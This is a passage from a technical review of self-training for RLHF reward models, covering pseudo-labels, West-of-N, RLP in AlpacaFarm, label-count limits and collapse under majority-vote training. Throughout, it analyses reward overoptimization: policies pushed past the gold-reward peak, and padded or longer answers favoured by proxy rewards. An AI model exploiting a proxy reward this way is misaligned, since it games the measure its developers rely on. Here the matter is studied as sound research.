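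With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the labels set the ceiling once the policy has moved 5.3 nats. Beyond that, the ceiling stays at 3.3σ.

Aouad and colleagues don't discuss pseudo-labels, but their proof covers them because it lets the policy depend on the comparisons in any way. For example, we could fit a reward model to the 10,000 labels, have it label another 90,000 pairs, and fit a second reward model to all 100,000. The second model's scores would still depend on only the annotator's 10,000 judgments, so M would stay at 10,000 and the ceiling at 3.3σ. If the annotator labeled the other 90,000 pairs instead, the ceiling would rise to 3.9σ.

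Aouad and colleagues tested whether real reward models follow this pattern. They had a 4-billion-parameter policy write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, including coding questions, mathematics and creative writing. Their gold model judged the responses in 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these judgments, ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any N.

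For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten training sizes, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fits for √log M and log M were statistically indistinguishable for this proxy. In the same test, √log M fit better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the peak rises very slowly with M than that it is linear in √log M.

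The pattern also held when the researchers drew noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, though the fit was slightly looser. It held again when they replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the same 8,192 responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They haven't tested it with human preferences or by training a policy. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000. Some of the gain from more labels may therefore come from more varied prompts.

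If the formula is right, adding labels raises the gold peak slowly even when the labels are real. Doubling M from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises √log M by 0.11, from 3.035 to 3.147. Going from the smallest training set, 600 comparisons, to the largest, 300,000, raises it by 1.02. So if someone added 10,000 pseudo-labels to 10,000 real labels, and every pseudo-label were as good as a judgment from the gold model, the peak would rise about a ninth as much as it does between the smallest and largest training sets.

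Counting pseudo-labels as human labels could also lead a developer to optimize too far. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in line with log(pM), since a smaller budget leaves some of the labels' information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Suppose a developer has 10,000 human comparisons and 90,000 pseudo-labels, and sets the budget as if all 100,000 were human. The budget will be too high by log 10, or 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p. In best-of-N, that means drawing about ten times too many samples. This may reduce gold reward only modestly, because gold reward falls slowly just past the peak.

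The recommended budget comes from the theory, while the experimental fits concern only the height of the peak. A limit on the peak's height doesn't necessarily limit its location. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, the height equals the location times α/2, where α is the slope at the start of the curve. If self-training doesn't change α, a peak that can't get higher can't come later either. If α falls, the peak can come later without getting higher, though few developers would want that.

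A small test by Gao and colleagues also suggests that the number of labels is the limit. They trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for one pass, on the same 2,000 for four passes, and on 8,000 different comparisons for one pass. The extra passes did not improve gold reward, while the extra comparisons improved it substantially. But the repeated passes added no new responses, as self-training does. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons were also barely better than chance, so the test reveals little about a model that already ranks most pairs correctly.

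### Room below the ceiling

One good reply to the argument from the number of labels is that the bound is a ceiling, and a given reward model may be well below it. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of many sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons, and the larger proxies generally reached higher gold peaks. All of them had the same M, so the smaller ones can't have used all the information in the labels. Retraining might extract more of it. But the larger proxies did better because they had more capacity, and perhaps because they had learned more in pretraining. A student the same size as its teacher has neither advantage.

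The bound also assumes that gold rewards are independent, which isn't true of real responses. Two paraphrases of one answer are almost equally good, so judging one gives information about the other. Aouad and colleagues' own results depend on relationships like this. Each response in their training data appeared in only one comparison. If the rewards had been independent, the policy could have done no better than pick the winner of a comparison, on average 0.56σ above the mean, however many pairs the gold model judged. On new prompts, where the gold model had compared none of the responses, the policy would have gained nothing. In the experiment, gold reward did improve on new prompts, and the peak kept rising with M, so the proxies must have learned features of good answers that carry over from one prompt to another. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this kind of generalization.

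When judgments carry over between similar responses, unlabeled responses can also be useful because they can show which responses are similar, information the M labels don't contain. Wei and colleagues' theorem on neighboring examples describes this benefit, which disappears when the teacher's errors cluster.

Pretraining is another source of information that the bound leaves out. A language model may well have learned from its pretraining text that "a sponge" answers Gao and colleagues' riddle about something full of holes that holds water. A few thousand comparisons can teach a reward model that people prefer correct answers, and what it learned in pretraining then determines which answers it treats as correct. The policy in the theorem has no such knowledge, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to a pretrained reward model. But the reward model had the same pretraining before its first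 round of training on human labels, so self-training can help in this way only if the second round brings out knowledge that the first left unused.

### Learning the wrong answers

A wrong pseudo-label can do more harm than a useless one. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which describes a reward model trained on preference labels it assigned itself, names the spread of errors from noisy pseudo-labels as a principal challenge, because it can make the model worse from one round to the next. It is hard to measure how much of the damage comes from wrong preference labels, since nobody knows for certain which ones are wrong, whereas in mathematics researchers can check whether a label is correct.

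*When Self-Belief Misleads* took this approach with about 17,000 mathematics problems, but trained policies, not reward models. For each problem, a policy wrote eight solutions. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label, and solutions that reached it earned a reward. The researchers compared this with training on the true answers, and with a version of the majority-answer method that gave zero weight to every problem where the majority was wrong.

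Training on all the majority answers brought early gains and then a collapse. Masking the wrong answers prevented the collapse. The same happened with models from two families and on both logic puzzles and mathematics. The masked version also learned from the policy's own majority answers, so the collapse must come from the wrong labels and not from self-labeling in general.

Suppose a policy gives a particular wrong answer to a problem 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers 25% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If matching it earns a reward of 1 and the KL penalty is λ = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the wrong answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, relative to the other answers. The wrong answer's share rises to 83%, the right answer's share falls to 10%, and the wrong answer wins the next vote easily. If the right answer had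 started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the same step would have raised the right answer's share to 83%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, came to a similar conclusion after studying many rewards of this type, some based on agreement between answers and others on the policy's confidence. All of these rewards sharpen the policy's initial preferences, which helps when the policy tends to be confident about the right answers and fails badly otherwise. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise reports collapses under majority voting and under a confidence reward when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on science questions. Only models specialized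 in mathematics were partly robust.

But He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all of the policy's initial preferences were wrong. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly and then fell to zero, while labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy kept getting more accurate. When the researchers stopped updating the copy, accuracy stayed at around 25%. Using labels from a copy that changes more slowly than the policy seems to interrupt the loop, at least for a while.

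In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, pseudo-labels improved a model when used alone but hurt it when added to a small set of true answers. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 14.7% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 32.0% after training on majority answers and 41.1% after training on true answers. When the researchers supplied true answers for a random 20% of the problems and kept majority answers for the rest, the model scored only 32.2%. It scored higher when they trained it on that 20% alone.

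The best result with 20% true answers was 37.1%, from a method that uses a small classifier to predict which majority answers are right. It trains on the most reliable ones, requests true answers for some of the others, and discards the rest. Removing the reliable pseudo-labels lowered performance, but the classifier learned to recognize them from true answers, which a purely self-trained system doesn't have. Filters that rely only on the model's own signals protect less well. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, they reduce the tendency to confirm existing beliefs, but the reward still depends on the answers the model already gives.

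Reward models may be less exposed to this loop than policies. In majority-vote training, the same model writes the answers, labels them and learns from the labels at every step. RLP and West-of-N, in their basic form, label one set of responses and retrain the reward model once, so errors have less chance to compound. SAVE is closer to the majority-vote experiments because its reward model and policy keep changing together. The majority-vote experiments tracked accuracy over the course of training, so they don't show where a gold peak falls on the KL axis.

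The harm from a wrong pseudo-label depends on which of the reward model's rankings it changes. Suppose the model already scores a padded answer above a good one. If retraining only widens that gap, best-of-N picks the padded answer as often as before and the gold peak stays where it was. If retraining also raises the scores of other padded answers, some of them will overtake better responses. Best-of-N would then start picking padded answers at a smaller N, and the gold peak would come earlier.

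## Best-of-N results for reward models trained on their own best and worst picks

Pace and colleagues ran the fullest test of self-training under best-of-N in their West-of-N experiments, which trained a reward model on the best and worst responses from a pool of policy samples. They first released the paper in January 2024 and presented it as a poster at an ICLR workshop that year. Most of the experiments use T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, as both policy and reward model. A later addition uses Gemma 2B, a smaller Google model. Both are weak by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to newer models.

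### Training the student

The main experiments used 129,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and 64,000 pairs of model-written summaries that labelers had compared. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the human summaries and trained a teacher on half of the comparisons. The teacher reads two summaries side by side and picks one. For each post in the other half of the data, the policy wrote 64 new summaries, and the teacher chose the best and the worst.

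Comparing every pair of the 64 summaries would take 2,016 comparisons per post, so the researchers ran a knockout tournament. It starts with 32 random pairs, then matches winners against winners and losers against losers until one of each remains. This takes only 94 comparisons. However, one early mistake by the teacher can knock out the best summary.

The student then learned from an equal mix of the original human-labeled pairs and the new pseudo-labeled ones. Unlike its teacher, it scores each response separately.

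To measure output quality, the researchers had each reward model choose the best of 64 policy samples, and a judge compared that choice with a single ordinary sample from the same policy. A random pick would win about 50% of the time. One judge, the Autorater, is a T5-Large model trained on the human comparisons held out for testing. The other is GPT-4, which judged each pair twice, once in each order.

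### Results on Reddit summaries

| Training data for the reward model | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence pairs | Best-of-64 win rate (Autorater) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus naive self-training | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |
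| All the human labels | 71.6% | 78.4% | 89.7% |

West-of-N raised the win rate from 85.2% to 90.4%, a gain of 5.2 points. Each win rate is an average over 1,000 prompts, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/1000), or 1.1 points before and 0.9 points after. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 2.3 to 8.1 points. In the paper's other tables, the starting win rate is 86.1%, which would reduce the gain to 4.3 points, still about three standard errors.

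This calculation treats the two win rates as independent. If both reward models chose from the same samples, the true error is probably a little smaller. But the calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, and the tables give only one number per reward model.

A gain of 5.2 points is large for this measure. A reward model that ranked summaries exactly as the judge does would win 98.5% of the time, because its pick from 64 samples would lose only if the one additional random sample were the best of all 65. The original reward model fell 13.3 points short of that, and West-of-N closed about two-fifths of the gap.

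When GPT-4 judged the summaries, the win rate rose only from 72.8% to 75.0%. The standard error of that difference is at most about 2 points, so GPT-4's verdicts alone are not enough to show that the summaries improved.

### Why the pairs have to be extreme

Naive self-training uses two policy samples without searching for the best and worst. In Pace and colleagues' test, it lowered the reward model's accuracy by 0.7 points on all held-out pairs and by 1.4 points on the pairs labelers were most sure about, and it barely changed the best-of-64 win rate. A reward model gains little from training on its own labels for such pairs, and some of those labels are wrong.

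As the researchers increased the pool from two responses towards 64, the student overtook the original reward model. They also asked GPT-4 whether the response picked as best in each pair was better than the one picked as worst. GPT-4 agreed with these picks more often as the pool grew, and eventually more often than it agreed with the labelers' high-confidence choices.

Pairing the best response with a random one worked much less well. Its win rate of 87.0% was within sampling error of the original 85.2% and 3.4 points below West-of-N's, with a standard error of 1.4 on that difference. The choice of rejected response therefore seems to matter. One likely reason is that a random response is sometimes as good as the supposed best one, which leads to label errors.

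Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, suggest another. They worked out which reward function the Bradley–Terry loss would recover from unlimited pairs with correct labels. Let F be the share of the policy's responses that a given response beats. If no single response is common, and the rejected response comes from a separate draw, their formulas reduce to

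best versus random: r = (N − 1) · log F + constant

best versus worst: r = (N − 1) · log(F/(1 − F)) + constant

When both responses come from the same pool, as in West-of-N, the learned rewards approach these formulas as N grows.

Both formulas rank responses correctly, but they space them differently. For example, when N = 64, the target margin between a response better than 98% of the policy's output and one better than 99% is 0.64 for training on best-versus-random pairs and 44 for training on best-versus-worst pairs. Best-of-64 depends on telling such responses apart, but a real reward model only approximates its target and can easily fail to reproduce a margin as small as 0.64.

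With a limited number of pairs, however, West-of-N has a weakness in ranking good responses against each other. The best of 64 responses is on average at the 98.5th percentile of the teacher's ranking, and the worst is at the 1.5th. The chance that the worst of 64 falls in the upper half is 1 in 2⁶⁴, so the student is practically never trained on a comparison of two good responses. It has to infer their order from whatever separates good responses from bad ones. Padding, for example, might be more common in good summaries than in terrible ones, yet still make a good summary worse.

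Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since larger pools widen the margins but connect fewer of the responses in between. They recommend large pools when labels are scarce and smaller ones when generating responses takes most of the resources. Labels take little effort to produce in self-training, which would favor smaller pools, but their analysis assumes correct labels, and West-of-N needs a large pool partly to get them. The trade-off matters for the gold peak because, at large N, the peak depends on the order of the few highest-scoring responses.

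### Compared with human labels

Training on all the human labels gave a win rate of 89.7%, compared with 90.4% for West-of-N with half of them. The difference is half a standard error, so adding pseudo-labels worked about as well as doubling the human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is because the human labels compare summaries that the policy would rarely generate.

The comparison somewhat favors West-of-N because its student learned from a side-by-side teacher, while the reward model trained on all the human labels did not. Doubling the labels is also a modest standard, because going from 32,000 comparisons to 64,000 raises √log M, which tracked peak gold reward in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, by only about 3%.

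The researchers repeated the test on Anthropic's dialogue data, 170,000 pairs of responses that people had rated for helpfulness or harmlessness.

| Best-of-64 win rate | Half the human labels | The same, plus West-of-N | All the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Autorater | 85.2% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Reddit, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 75.0% | 73.7% |
| Helpful, Autorater | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Helpful, GPT-4 | 77.5% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
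| Harmless, Autorater | 70.1% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Harmless, GPT-4 | 72.3% | 81.8% | 82.7% |

All six comparisons favor West-of-N over the original reward model. Only two of the gains exceed two standard errors (the Autorater's on Reddit and GPT-4's on harmlessness), but six gains out of six would be surprising if the method had no effect. Compared with using the full set of human labels, West-of-N does better in three cases and worse in three, always by less than one standard error.

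The Autorater's estimate of the gain is more than twice GPT-4's on Reddit, but about a third of GPT-4's on harmlessness. Neither judge is a gold reward model. The Autorater only estimates human preferences, and it is smaller than the reward models it judges. It agreed with 71.3% of the human comparisons on Reddit, about the same as the reward models, and it was trained on the same kind of comparisons. It may therefore share some of the reward models' mistakes and overstate the gain on Reddit. GPT-4 had no part in training these reward models, which makes the large gain it measured on harmlessness more convincing.

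West-of-N also improved reward models that started from machine-made labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a prompted language model labels the pairs. In contrast distillation (RLCD), a model writes one response to a favorable prompt and another to an unfavorable one, such as requests for a coherent and an incoherent summary. The reward model trained on RLCD labels had a held-out accuracy of 60.3% and gained 2.8 points in win rate under the Autorater. The RLAIF model had an accuracy of 68.6% and gained 3.2 points, and the model trained on human labels had an accuracy of 70.9% and gained 4.3. This fits the expectation that better teachers produce better pseudo-labels, though sampling error could explain the differences in gains. Pace and colleagues report that Gemma 2B also improved, starting from AI-labeled pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset.

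Adding RLAIF labels to the human labels performed worse than West-of-N on all three datasets and with both judges. On harmlessness, it lowered the Autorater win rate from 70.1% to 60.8%, which the researchers attributed to the prompted model's difficulty recognizing harmful content. But the RLAIF labels covered existing pairs in the human data, while the West-of-N labels covered policy samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' source.

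### Copying a better teacher

Part of the improvement may come from the teacher's side-by-side format. On Reddit, the student's held-out accuracy only matched the teacher's 72.5%. On helpfulness, the original scoring model was 65.5% accurate, the teacher 66.9% and the student 66.7%. The student beat the teacher only on harmlessness, 72.3% to 71.4%.

So on two of the three datasets, the student could have gained all its accuracy by copying a better model. The mathematics in Pukdee and colleagues also supports this explanation. They prove that if a perfect judge picks the best and worst responses, the ideal reward function ranks every pair as the judge would. If an imperfect teacher picks them according to a consistent ranking, the ideal student reproduces that ranking, including its mistakes. Best-of-N would then select the same responses with the student as with the teacher, and gold reward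 would peak at the same N.

The teacher's peak might come later than the original reward model's, since the teacher is more accurate. But the improvement would then come from comparing responses side by side, and a developer who has enough compute to run tournaments could get it without training a student. An easy control would be to let the teacher choose the best of 64 responses and measure how often its choice wins, but none of the paper's tables includes this. The researchers did try a scoring model as the teacher, and report that the side-by-side teacher led to larger gains. Copying the teacher therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement, but perhaps not all.

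### The second round

Pace and colleagues also ran the method twice on the Reddit data. After reinforcement learning, they drew new samples from the tuned policy and labeled them with the first round's reward model. They then trained a second student, again on equal amounts of human-labeled and pseudo-labeled pairs.

| Reddit summaries | Held-out accuracy | Best-of-64, Autorater | Best-of-64, GPT-4 |
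|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 86.1% | 72.8% |
| After one round | 72.5% | 90.4% | 75.0% |
| After two rounds | 71.5% | 91.2% | 80.8% |

Held-out accuracy fell by a point in the second round, but the chosen summaries improved. The 0.8-point gain measured by the Autorater is well within sampling error, but the 5.8-point gain measured by GPT-4 is about three standard errors. The researchers attribute this mismatch to held-out accuracy being measured on summaries unlike those the policy writes. Similarly, dropping the pseudo-labeled pairs that the policy was least likely to write raised accuracy less than dropping the pairs with the least confident labels, but the resulting reward model picked better summaries.

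The paper's wording suggests that the first student was the teacher in the second round. If so, that teacher scored each summary separately, and copying a model that compares summaries side by side can't explain the second gain. The second round would then be the paper's best evidence that training on new policy samples helps in its own right.

The experiment with the second student is also the closest to the original hope for self-training, because that reward model learned from responses the policy wrote after tuning. If this keeps a reward model reliable for longer, the advantage should be greatest under heavy optimization. However, the published test again used best-of-64, and the paper gives no reinforcement learning result for this student.

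### One amount of optimization

Best-of-64 reaches about 3.2 nats of KL, which is often short of the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured. Pace and colleagues treat best-of-64 as a rough stand-in for the policy after reinforcement learning, but they also report one set of reinforcement learning results. On Reddit, the policy tuned with the original reward model won 82.2% of comparisons judged by the Autorater, and the policy tuned with the West-of-N reward model won 85.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 69.2% and 70.9%. Both gains from West-of-N are less than two standard errors.

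These results don't show where a peak occurs either. The researchers used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 for every reward model and did not report how far each policy moved from the initial policy. If the reward models' scores differed in scale, the two policies may have stopped at different points on their curves.

The researchers also kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. If that reward came from the proxy, this rule favors checkpoints past the peak in gold reward, because proxy reward keeps rising there. In one reinforcement learning run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's rating under its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

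West-of-N also optimizes against a proxy when it creates its labels. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of harm from this up to N = 64, but their check could easily miss it. They measured how often GPT-4 agreed that the best response beat the worst, which gets easier to judge as the pool grows because the worst response gets worse. The proxy could overrate a summary and pick it over a much better one, and that summary could still be better than the worst of 64.

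*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) used a model's own best-of-n picks as reference answers for reinforcement learning, not as training data for a reward model. Performance improved up to n = 30 and fell at 40 and 50. The results are hard to interpret because the worst of five samples served as a better reference than a single random sample. Still, they are a reason not to assume that picks from a pool of 64 are safe with every teacher.

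West-of-N improved the output at about 3.2 nats (N = 64), but that improvement is compatible with a gold peak that comes later, earlier or at the same point. Suppose the original reward model follows Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and self-training changes these to 1.4 and 0.4. At N = 64, the self-trained model's gold reward is 1.22, which is 24% higher than the original's 0.99. But its gold reward peaks at N of about 57, while the original's peaks at about 147, and beyond roughly 3,300 samples the original model gives the higher gold reward.

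These coefficients are invented, and nothing suggests that West-of-N behaves this way. But Pace and colleagues didn't measure where the gold score peaked for any of their reward models, so their results can't rule it out. Testing this would require running the original reward model, the teacher and the student on pools of thousands of responses per prompt and scoring their picks with a gold model.

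## Reinforcement learning results in AlpacaFarm

Reinforcement learning can optimize a policy much further than best-of-64 can. The main test of self-training under reinforcement learning is Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which Lang and colleagues ran in the AlpacaFarm simulator. They report win rates rather than gold rewards, and what we can infer about overoptimization from those win rates depends on how the simulator works.

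### The simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* divides 42,000 instructions into four parts. The first 10,000 come with example answers, and fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these produces the starting policy. Another 10,000 are for preference comparisons, 20,000 are unlabeled prompts for methods such as PPO, and 2,000 are for validation. For each instruction in the preference part, the starting policy writes two responses and an annotator picks the better one.

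The simulated annotator is a pool of 13 prompted models: five versions of GPT-4, four of ChatGPT and four of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in format and in the worked examples they contain, and two of the GPT-4 prompts tell the model to prefer long or short responses. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses because the models often favored whichever came first. For training labels only, they also replaced half of the verdicts with coin tosses, which reverses 25% of all verdicts.

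This makes the labels less accurate, but the aim was to imitate people, who disagree a lot. A single GPT-4 prompt already agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, against 66% for another human, but it was far too consistent. One annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and only 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. The rate was 26% for the pool and 43% for the pool with flipped labels.

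### Label noise and the downturn

AlpacaFarm trained reward models on three sets of labels (human, noisy simulated, and single-prompt GPT-4) and optimized against each model. With the human and the noisy simulated labels, win rates rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-N did best at an N of around 16. With the GPT-4 labels, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which did not happen with human labels.

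A further test with best-of-N showed that the flipped labels caused most of the downturn. Without flips, win rates kept rising with N, whether the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt or from all 13 annotators. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that made win rates fall.

The finding of no overoptimization applies only to the range tested, from N = 16 to N = 1,024, or about 1.8 to 5.9 nats of KL. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even without label noise, but their proxies were smaller than the gold model and they went up to N = 60,000. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that imitates one consistent GPT-4 prompt, performance may simply peak later.

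Random flips make each label less informative without favoring any particular kind of response. Reversing a quarter of the labels halves their average lean toward the better response, so it takes at least four times as many labels to estimate that lean with the same precision. Much of the early downturn in AlpacaFarm therefore seems to come from having too few clean labels. Das and colleagues showed that retraining can sometimes correct such random errors, so any benefit of self-training in AlpacaFarm may come from averaging away the flips.

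### What a win rate measures

*AlpacaFarm* evaluates each policy on 805 instructions from five public collections. An annotator from the pool, this time without flips, compares each of the policy's answers with one from Davinci003, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. For the human win rate, people provide both the training labels and the final judgments, so the two columns in the paper's results differ in their policies as well as their judges.

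Like a gold reward model, the simulated annotators both label the training pairs and judge the outcome. But a gold model gives a response the same score every time, and the difference between two scores shows how much better one response is. The simulated annotators only pick the better response in a pair, and a different annotator may pick differently.

A change in gold reward also affects the win rate more when the two responses being compared have similar rewards. Suppose a policy's gold reward equals Davinci003's on one prompt and is 4 points higher on another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy wins 50% and 98% of the time, or 74% on average. Raising the first response's reward by one point lifts the average win rate to 86%, while raising the second's by one point lifts it only to 75%, although average gold reward rises equally in both cases. A win rate can also understate damage.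 If optimization ruined 5% of a policy's answers, the win rate would drop by at most 5 points, however bad those answers were. Win rate and average gold reward could therefore peak at different amounts of optimization.

The simulator ranks methods much as people do, with a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human rankings across the methods and models compared. A policy that improves in simulation may still be no better for people. PPO on noisy simulated labels raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but when people judged the best PPO policy trained on these labels, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the starting policy. PPO on the consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50% with human judges, so the noise that makes the simulator realistic probably also made the policies trained on it worse.

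### Retraining on the policy's samples

Lang and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's data and default settings, with LLaMA-7B as both policy and reward model. To build RLP's pseudo-labeled pairs, they used a smaller language model to group ten responses to each instruction by meaning, putting two responses together if each implied the other. The preferred response came from the largest group, and instructions where that group held fewer than five responses were skipped. They then retrained the reward model on the 10,000 original pairs plus the new ones.

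The five-response threshold removes many open-ended instructions. No two of the ten responses to a request to describe the life and reign of King Charles II fell into the same group, while nine of the ten responses to a request to summarize a news article in a tweet did. The reward model is therefore retrained on few new examples of essays and stories, where a policy can easily pad its responses.

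RLP's other version replaces the pseudo-labels with an added loss on the reward model's internal representation.

| | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| RLP without pseudo-labels | 49.1% | 56.5% |
| RLP with pseudo-labels | 50.2% | 57.4% |

Pseudo-labels had a higher win rate than PPO, by 3.4 points in simulation and 2.3 points with human raters. With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points for each win rate and about 2.5 points for the difference between two. The simulated gain is therefore 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 8.3 points, and the human gain is 0.9 standard errors. The true error may be smaller because all the policies answered the same instructions, but the simulated gain would reach the usual threshold for significance only if the two policies' wins on individual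 prompts had a correlation above about 0.5.

The version without pseudo-labels achieved most of the same improvement. Adding pseudo-labels raised the simulated win rate by 1.1 points and the human win rate by 0.9, both well within sampling error.

Another weakness of the comparison with PPO is that Lang and colleagues took PPO's AlpacaFarm results from the original paper instead of running it again alongside RLP. The human raters and the OpenAI models behind the annotators may have changed in between. Reinforcement learning results also vary from run to run, and the paper gives only one per method, without error bars. A better control would retrain the reward model on the original 10,000 pairs with a new random seed, tune another policy against it, and have the same judges compare that policy with RLP's.

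RLP also raised the win rate slightly on two smaller test sets, from 47.5% to 50.5% on 100 instructions from LLMBar (three more wins) and from 57.5% to 62.5% on 80 questions from the Vicuna set (four more wins). Those 80 questions also appear to be among the 805. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, RLP with pseudo-labels scored 37.3% and PPO scored 36.9%, so the policy's knowledge seems to have changed very little.

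Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a way to adapt the reward model without pseudo-labels or new samples. They retrain it on the original human comparisons but give each pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, the weight

w = π(y₁|x)·π(y₂|x) / (π₀(y₁|x)·π₀(y₂|x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. Ackermann and colleagues report better results than both PPO and RLP on AlpacaFarm and on a summarization task. So a developer may be able to reduce the mismatch between reward model and policy using only the labels already collected. The method has a limit, however. The error bound they prove grows with the largest weight, so the further the policy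 moves, the more original comparisons it needs for the same guarantee.

### What 56% to 59% agreement means

Lang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of making pseudo-labels, and checked each set against AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Agreement with the annotator | Simulated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judges two samples | 52% | 46.0% |
| Reward model scores two samples | 56% | 48.9% |
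| Ten samples grouped by meaning, no threshold | 55% | 48.7% |
| Ten samples grouped by meaning, with threshold (full RLP) | 59% | 50.2% |

The second row shows naive self-training. Its labels were only six points better than chance, but its win rate was 2.1 points above PPO's, a difference within sampling error. Naive self-training also produced no clear gain in Pace and colleagues' best-of-64 test.

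Win rates and agreement follow the same order in all four rows. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would match this way about once in 24 tries, so the table is modest evidence that better pseudo-labels make better policies. The paper credits part of the improvement to sampling ten responses instead of two, but without the threshold, the grouped labels were no more accurate than the reward model's own. The threshold accounts for the rise from 55% to 59%, perhaps partly because it keeps instructions that are easier for any labeler.

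Taken at face value, 59% agreement means the annotator would reverse 41 of every 100 pseudo-labels. But some of those disagreements come from the annotator's own noise, which AlpacaFarm's figures allow us to correct for roughly. If all pairs are equally hard and the pool picks the better response with probability q, then q has to be about 0.80 for one annotation to differ from the majority of three others 26% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers q to 0.65, which implies a disagreement rate of 43%, the same as AlpacaFarm's measurement.

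Even a perfect labeler would then agree with the pool only 80% of the time, or 65% if the verdicts included flips. Lang and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. A labeler that picks the better response with probability a would agree with the annotator at a rate of

a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

Solving for a gives the following estimates.

| Measured agreement | Share correct if the annotator's labels had no flips | Share correct if 25% had flips |
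|---|---|---|
| 56% (reward model scores two samples) | 60% | 70% |
| 59% (full RLP) | 65% | 80% |

By these estimates, between a fifth and two-fifths of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a tuned policy's samples may be harder to tell apart than the pairs behind AlpacaFarm's figures. Errors at this rate can average out over many labels if they are independent, but these labels come from one policy and one reward model, whose mistakes tend to repeat.

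*AlpacaFarm* found that its simulated annotators chose the longer of two responses 64% of the time, so always picking the longer one would agree with them at that rate, or 57% of the time with label flips. RLP's labels, at 59%, were about as accurate as this much simpler rule, though the figures come from different sets of pairs.

### Longer responses

Length probably influenced RLP's pseudo-labels. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters, 14% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 449. In the paper's example, a request to define artificial intelligence, the preferred response has four sentences and the rejected one has two. A reward model trained on many such pairs is likely to reward length more than it did before.

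The policies' answers show the same tendency in the one example the paper prints. Asked what drawers to have for clothes, the PPO policy wrote a single paragraph. The policy tuned with pseudo-labels listed ten drawers, including one for cleaning supplies and another for first-aid kits and sewing supplies. Lang and colleagues present this answer as more comprehensive, but part of it is not about clothes.

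According to *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the simulated annotators. ChatGPT's results suggest that the effect of length on win rates can be large. It won 61.4% of comparisons with Davinci003 when told to stay under 1,000 characters and 89% without a limit, though the second figure comes from a slightly different simulated annotator.

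PPO had already made responses longer before any self-training. The tables in AlpacaFarm's appendix show that the average of 637 after PPO is in characters, not tokens, so responses had more than doubled in length. That was after 20 steps with simulated labels, and the average reached 863 after 80 steps. With human labels, the average fell from 683 characters after 40 steps to 496 after 200, so longer answers alone can't explain the drop in win rate under heavy optimization there.

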